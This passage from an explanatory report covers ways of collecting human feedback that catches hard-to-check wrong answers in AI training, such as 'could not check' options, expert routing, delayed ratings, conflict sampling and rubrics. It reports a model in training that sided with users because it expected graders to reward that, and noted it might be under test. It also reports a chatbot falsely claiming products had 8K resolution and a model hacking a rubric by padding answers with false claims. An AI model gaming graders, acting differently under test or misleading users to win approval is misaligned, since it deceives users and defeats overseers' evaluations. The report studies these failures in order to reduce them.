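The preferences were put into training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognise that it is being tested. In one such case, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. An ordinary evaluation would have recorded this as good behaviour.

This evidence comes from real models in training, but it supports only part of the concern about unchecked answers. The experiment varied what the grader preferred, not how well it could check answers, so it doesn't show that reward-seeking models make more errors in subjects where checking is hard. The o3 run also aimed to improve the model's capabilities rather than to win approval from human raters. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

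## Collecting feedback that covers hard-to-check answers

Corrections and audits estimate how often raters approve wrong answers, but a company can also make these approvals less frequent by changing how it collects feedback. Several of the possible changes replace false approvals with missing labels, which is usually worthwhile because missing labels harm a reward model much less than wrong ones do.

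### A "could not check" button

Most rating forms have no separate option for raters who can't tell whether an answer is right. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, raters chose one of six strengths of preference or "neither response is valid". The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has one option for ties, where both answers are equally good, and another that covers both "both bad" and "cannot judge". Nobody can count errors from that combined label, because it mixes answers that raters found wrong with answers they couldn't assess.

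In the invented example with 10,000 answers, raters approved 2,900 hard answers, of which about 928 were wrong. If they had instead marked 2,000 of the 2,900 "could not check", without regard to which were right, about 288 false approvals would remain, a fall of more than two-thirds. But 32% of the remaining approvals would still be wrong, because that share falls only if raters use "could not check" more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

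The button is easy to add, but raters paid a fixed amount per verdict have a reason not to press it. Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a bonus that removes this reason in *Double or Nothing*. The company hides some questions with known answers among the rest and chooses a threshold T, the confidence above which it wants a verdict. Each correct verdict on a hidden question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and any wrong verdict reduces it to zero. A rater who is right with probability p multiplies the bonus by p/T on average, so giving a verdict pays only if p is above T.

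With T at 75%, three hidden questions and a maximum bonus of $1, a rater earns $1 for three correct verdicts, 75 cents for two and a skip, and 42 cents for skipping all three. Shah and Zhou proved that no scheme can give every rater the right incentive unless it pays people who skip everything. They tested the bonus on nine labelling tasks, such as recognising images and transcribing speech. Data quality often at least doubled, for the same total cost or less.

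If 83% of a chatbot's answers are right, a rater who approves every answer unread will be right 83% of the time and would be rewarded under a 75% threshold. The company can prevent this by making sure that half of the hidden answers are wrong.

The bonus also depends on raters knowing what they don't know. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) notes that workers' confidence is often closely related to their ability, but Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were worse at rejecting wrong answers about it. The button therefore doesn't help with errors that raters confidently miss. It also leaves many hard answers unlabeled, so somebody else has to check at least a sample of them.

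### Logs of time and sources

Once the software exists, recording the minutes raters spend and the sources they open takes little extra work, though it intrudes on their privacy. A company can use the log to treat an approval given after ten seconds, with no source opened, as a missing verdict, but the log doesn't remove any fault by itself.

A long search is much weaker evidence that a rater was right to approve an answer. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. After reading each answer, they spent about 20 minutes researching it online. This made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

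GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants who had no further help ended with an accuracy of 74%, so they must have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. Accepting every answer unread would have been just as accurate, even though a log would have shown 20 minutes of apparently careful checking each time.

### Routing hard answers to experts

The dataset from Wang and colleagues is a large-scale example of expert routing. More than 6,400 people rated its 40,476 pairs. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming tasks to people with software engineering experience, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two benchmarks, about 10 points above the best earlier results. But the dataset is also more varied than its predecessor and over four times as large, so it's unclear how much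 of the improvement came from the experts.

Its rules made raters skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so answers in the subjects where errors matter most had no chance of being verified. The team also removed pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, partly because this suggested that some raters had missed something important. Those pairs would have been good candidates for review by a second expert.

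Expertise can matter even when there are no facts to look up. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowdworkers judged replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

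The main difficulty is time. If a hard answer takes two hours to check, as in the earlier audit example, experts would need 6,000 hours to check all 3,000. Sending them only the answers on which ordinary raters disagree would save time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, gives some support for this approach. An expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of items when the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% when it was split.

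But most people can recognise hostility towards immigrants without special training. In the earlier tax example, three raters unanimously approved about half of the wrong answers, so experts would never see those answers if only disagreements were sent to them. Routing by subject or by "could not check" is safer than routing by disagreement. Experts will still miss some errors, and their verdicts introduce differential verification.

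### Asking again once the outcome is known

Some errors become obvious later, even to someone who couldn't have found them by reading the answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed feedback with a simulated shopping assistant. A simulated customer described a requirement, took the chatbot's advice and either bought one of three products or bought nothing. A purchase scored −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement and up to 1 if it did, with cheaper products scoring higher. Buying nothing scored 0.

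When customers rated the chatbot immediately, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but the average score fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers rated the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision, the average score rose during training and ended above zero. In the same television case, this chatbot correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution. Delayed ratings also gave better results in a later study with real people.

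Simulating the outcome avoids the long wait for a real one. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be inaccurate as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulator's mistakes, because the chatbot then isn't rewarded for raising false hopes. This removes an incentive to mislead, but it doesn't supply facts that the simulator lacks. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact about the product, but simulating what happens after someone claims a tax deduction requires information about whether the deduction is allowed.

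Asking people how things turned out avoids this problem, but outcomes arrive late and only for people who followed the advice. Some of those people won't reply, and the angriest may be the most likely to respond. By the time the replies arrive, the company may have replaced the model.

People also change their minds for no particular reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. These were matters of taste, and judgments of correctness may be more stable. Still, a company that asks users again after they learn the outcome should also ask a control group again that hasn't learned it. Otherwise it could mistake ordinary inconsistency for newly discovered errors.

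### Reviewing answers where the models disagree

A company can also choose what to review by comparing its reward model with its policy. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called conflict-aware sampling:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each answer y, giving r(y), and the policy's log-probability of writing it gives ℓ(y).
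3. Each answer gets a conflict score, where r̄ and ℓ̄ are the averages over the eight answers and s is a standard deviation:

|(r(y) − r̄)/s_r − (ℓ(y) − ℓ̄)/s_ℓ|

4. The prompt and its answers go to reviewers if the two models rank the answers differently enough and the average conflict score is above a threshold.
5. The reviewers' verdicts retrain the reward model, which then trains the policy.

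Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness, starting with reward models trained on limited data. They compared it with reviewing the same number of randomly chosen answers. The table shows the results at the strictest threshold for each task, with GPT-4o in place of human reviewers.

| Answers reviewed | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
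| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High conflict | −3.53 | 3.31 |

High-conflict review beat random review at every threshold, but its advantage is harder to explain because random review also improved as the threshold rose. Random review's safety score went from 2.04 to −1.46 (lower is better), even though a stricter threshold sends fewer answers to reviewers. Reviewing fewer random answers shouldn't help, so something besides the choice of answers must have affected the scores. The experiment also doesn't show how well human reviewers would judge high-conflict answers, which may be unusually difficult.

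The method needs some extra computation and relatively few reviews, but it can't find errors that both models share. If a fluent wrong answer about tax is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measures, its conflict score is zero. Liu and colleagues consider agreement fairly safe because they assume the policy starts out strong. That assumption is weakest in subjects where neither model had reliable data. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement among language models to decide where experts should refine labelling instructions, so it also misses errors that the models share. A company that uses either method should reserve part of its review budget for randomly chosen answers, including those on which the models agree.

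### AI help for raters without expertise

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants received six questions to research for each of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 wrote these questions to help expose any mistake. Participants with the questions were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists later examined the questions for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

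In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 75% for the model alone and 73% for people who also read arguments for both possible answers.

An earlier study found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggested that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This can raise overall accuracy, but it catches no errors in subjects the rater knows nothing about.

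These experiments used old models, simple kinds of help and questions with only two possible answers, so better tools may well give better results. For example, Huang and colleagues' specialists became much more accurate when they judged evidence that AI agents had gathered. Because they had published in the relevant fields, they could probably tell whether the evidence supported a claim. AI help therefore seems most promising for people who have the knowledge but lack the time. For other raters, it is cheap to provide but may increase their confidence without improving their accuracy. A company should test AI help on answers with known errors before relying on it.

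Raters' beliefs about a model can also change their verdicts. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed people a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or crashed into obstacles. The participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious drive more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video beforehand.

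Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limitations. This takes almost no effort, and for chatbots it might discourage raters from approving answers out of general trust. But a rater who learns that a third of tax answers are wrong still doesn't know which ones, so the warning could lead them to flag more right answers unless they also have a "could not check" button.

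### Training only on what a program can score

The most drastic change is to stop using human verdicts and train only on tasks that a program can score. If the program is sound, this removes false approvals, and scoring each extra answer takes almost no work. But the model gets no training signal from answers that no program can score, so it can improve on them only if what it learns from other tasks carries over.

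In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much carries over. They trained copies of a small language model with the same algorithm, giving each copy 5,000 prompts but varying the prompts and rewards. They then tested the copies on mathematics and on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares each answer with another model's.

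| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, scored against known answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics with a program, then chat with a reward model | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |

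Training on mathematics alone greatly improved open-ended answers, but training on chat with a reward model improved them much more. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts with known answers still fell short, scoring 30.3% and 65.0% on the open-ended benchmarks. A different AI judge gave lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained model first.

These benchmarks measure which answers a judge prefers, so they can't show whether the chat-trained model was right more often. That model also had an advantage on them, because its reward model had learned from human preferences and the judges reward similar qualities. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, the chat-trained model scored 49.0%, compared with 43.4% and 38.9% for the two models trained on checkable answers. The reward model evidently didn't harm accuracy on GPQA, but a short multiple-choice test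 is weak evidence of accuracy in long answers on tax law.

A company that uses no human verdicts would therefore give up much of the improvement that judges can see in open-ended answers. The last row of the table suggests a sensible compromise of using a program to check answers wherever one exists and saving human effort for the rest.

### Scoring rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one question. For a tax question, an expert might give three points for stating the correct deadline and one for mentioning the penalty. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the points that the answer earns. The expert's time is the main cost, but one rubric can score thousands of answers to the same question. The expert establishes the correct deadline in advance, so catching a wrong one no longer depends on a rater.

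*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which expert-written rubrics improved how well models followed complex instructions. The gains extended to new tasks for models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. In another study it describes, combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic scoring for closed ones worked better than either alone.

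In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using machine-written rubrics and either a weak or a strong AI grader. Three leading models then checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited at each stage. With the weak grader, the share of these credits rejected by all three models rose during training, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

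Even accurate grading didn't guarantee better answers. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Judges from the same three model families who didn't use the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the new model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

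The rubrics' contents probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. A model could therefore raise its score by adding claims, and the trained model's longer answers did contain more false ones. Doctors wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 76% of their weight also rewards inclusion, so having experts write rubrics instead of machines may not fix the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the models on HealthBench. All of their judges were AI models, so human experts might disagree with some of the verdicts.

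A rubric thus prevents false approvals only for the claims it covers. Experts should include a heavy penalty for any false statement, although the grader then has to check claims the expert never anticipated. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses rubrics written by legal annotators to score answers automatically, then keeps a pair only if a human reviewer agrees with the automatic preference. This filtering produces clean labels but may discard the hardest legal questions.

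### Which change to make first

Logging how each answer got its label and auditing a small random sample will usually show which fault is largest. If some kinds of answer have no chance of being checked, the company should fix that first, because it can't measure the other faults in those answers until someone checks a few of them.

| Fault found | First change to make | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
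| No chance of verification | Have experts check a random sample of the missing kind | Errors that the experts miss |
| Missing not at random | Ask a random sample of users for a verdict and pursue those who don't reply | Errors that users don't notice |
| Missing at random | Weight the existing labels, and collect more only if the estimates are too imprecise | False approvals |
| False approvals because raters lack expertise | Add a "could not check" button and send those answers to experts | Errors that raters miss with confidence |
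| False approvals because raters lack time | Allow more time and supply evidence that an AI has gathered | Errors that the evidence doesn't reveal |
| False approvals that only events can expose | Ask again once the outcome is known | Errors with no visible consequence |
| False approvals on questions that recur often | Have an expert write a rubric that also penalises false claims | Errors that the rubric doesn't cover |
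| Differential verification | Check a random subset by both methods | Errors that both methods miss |
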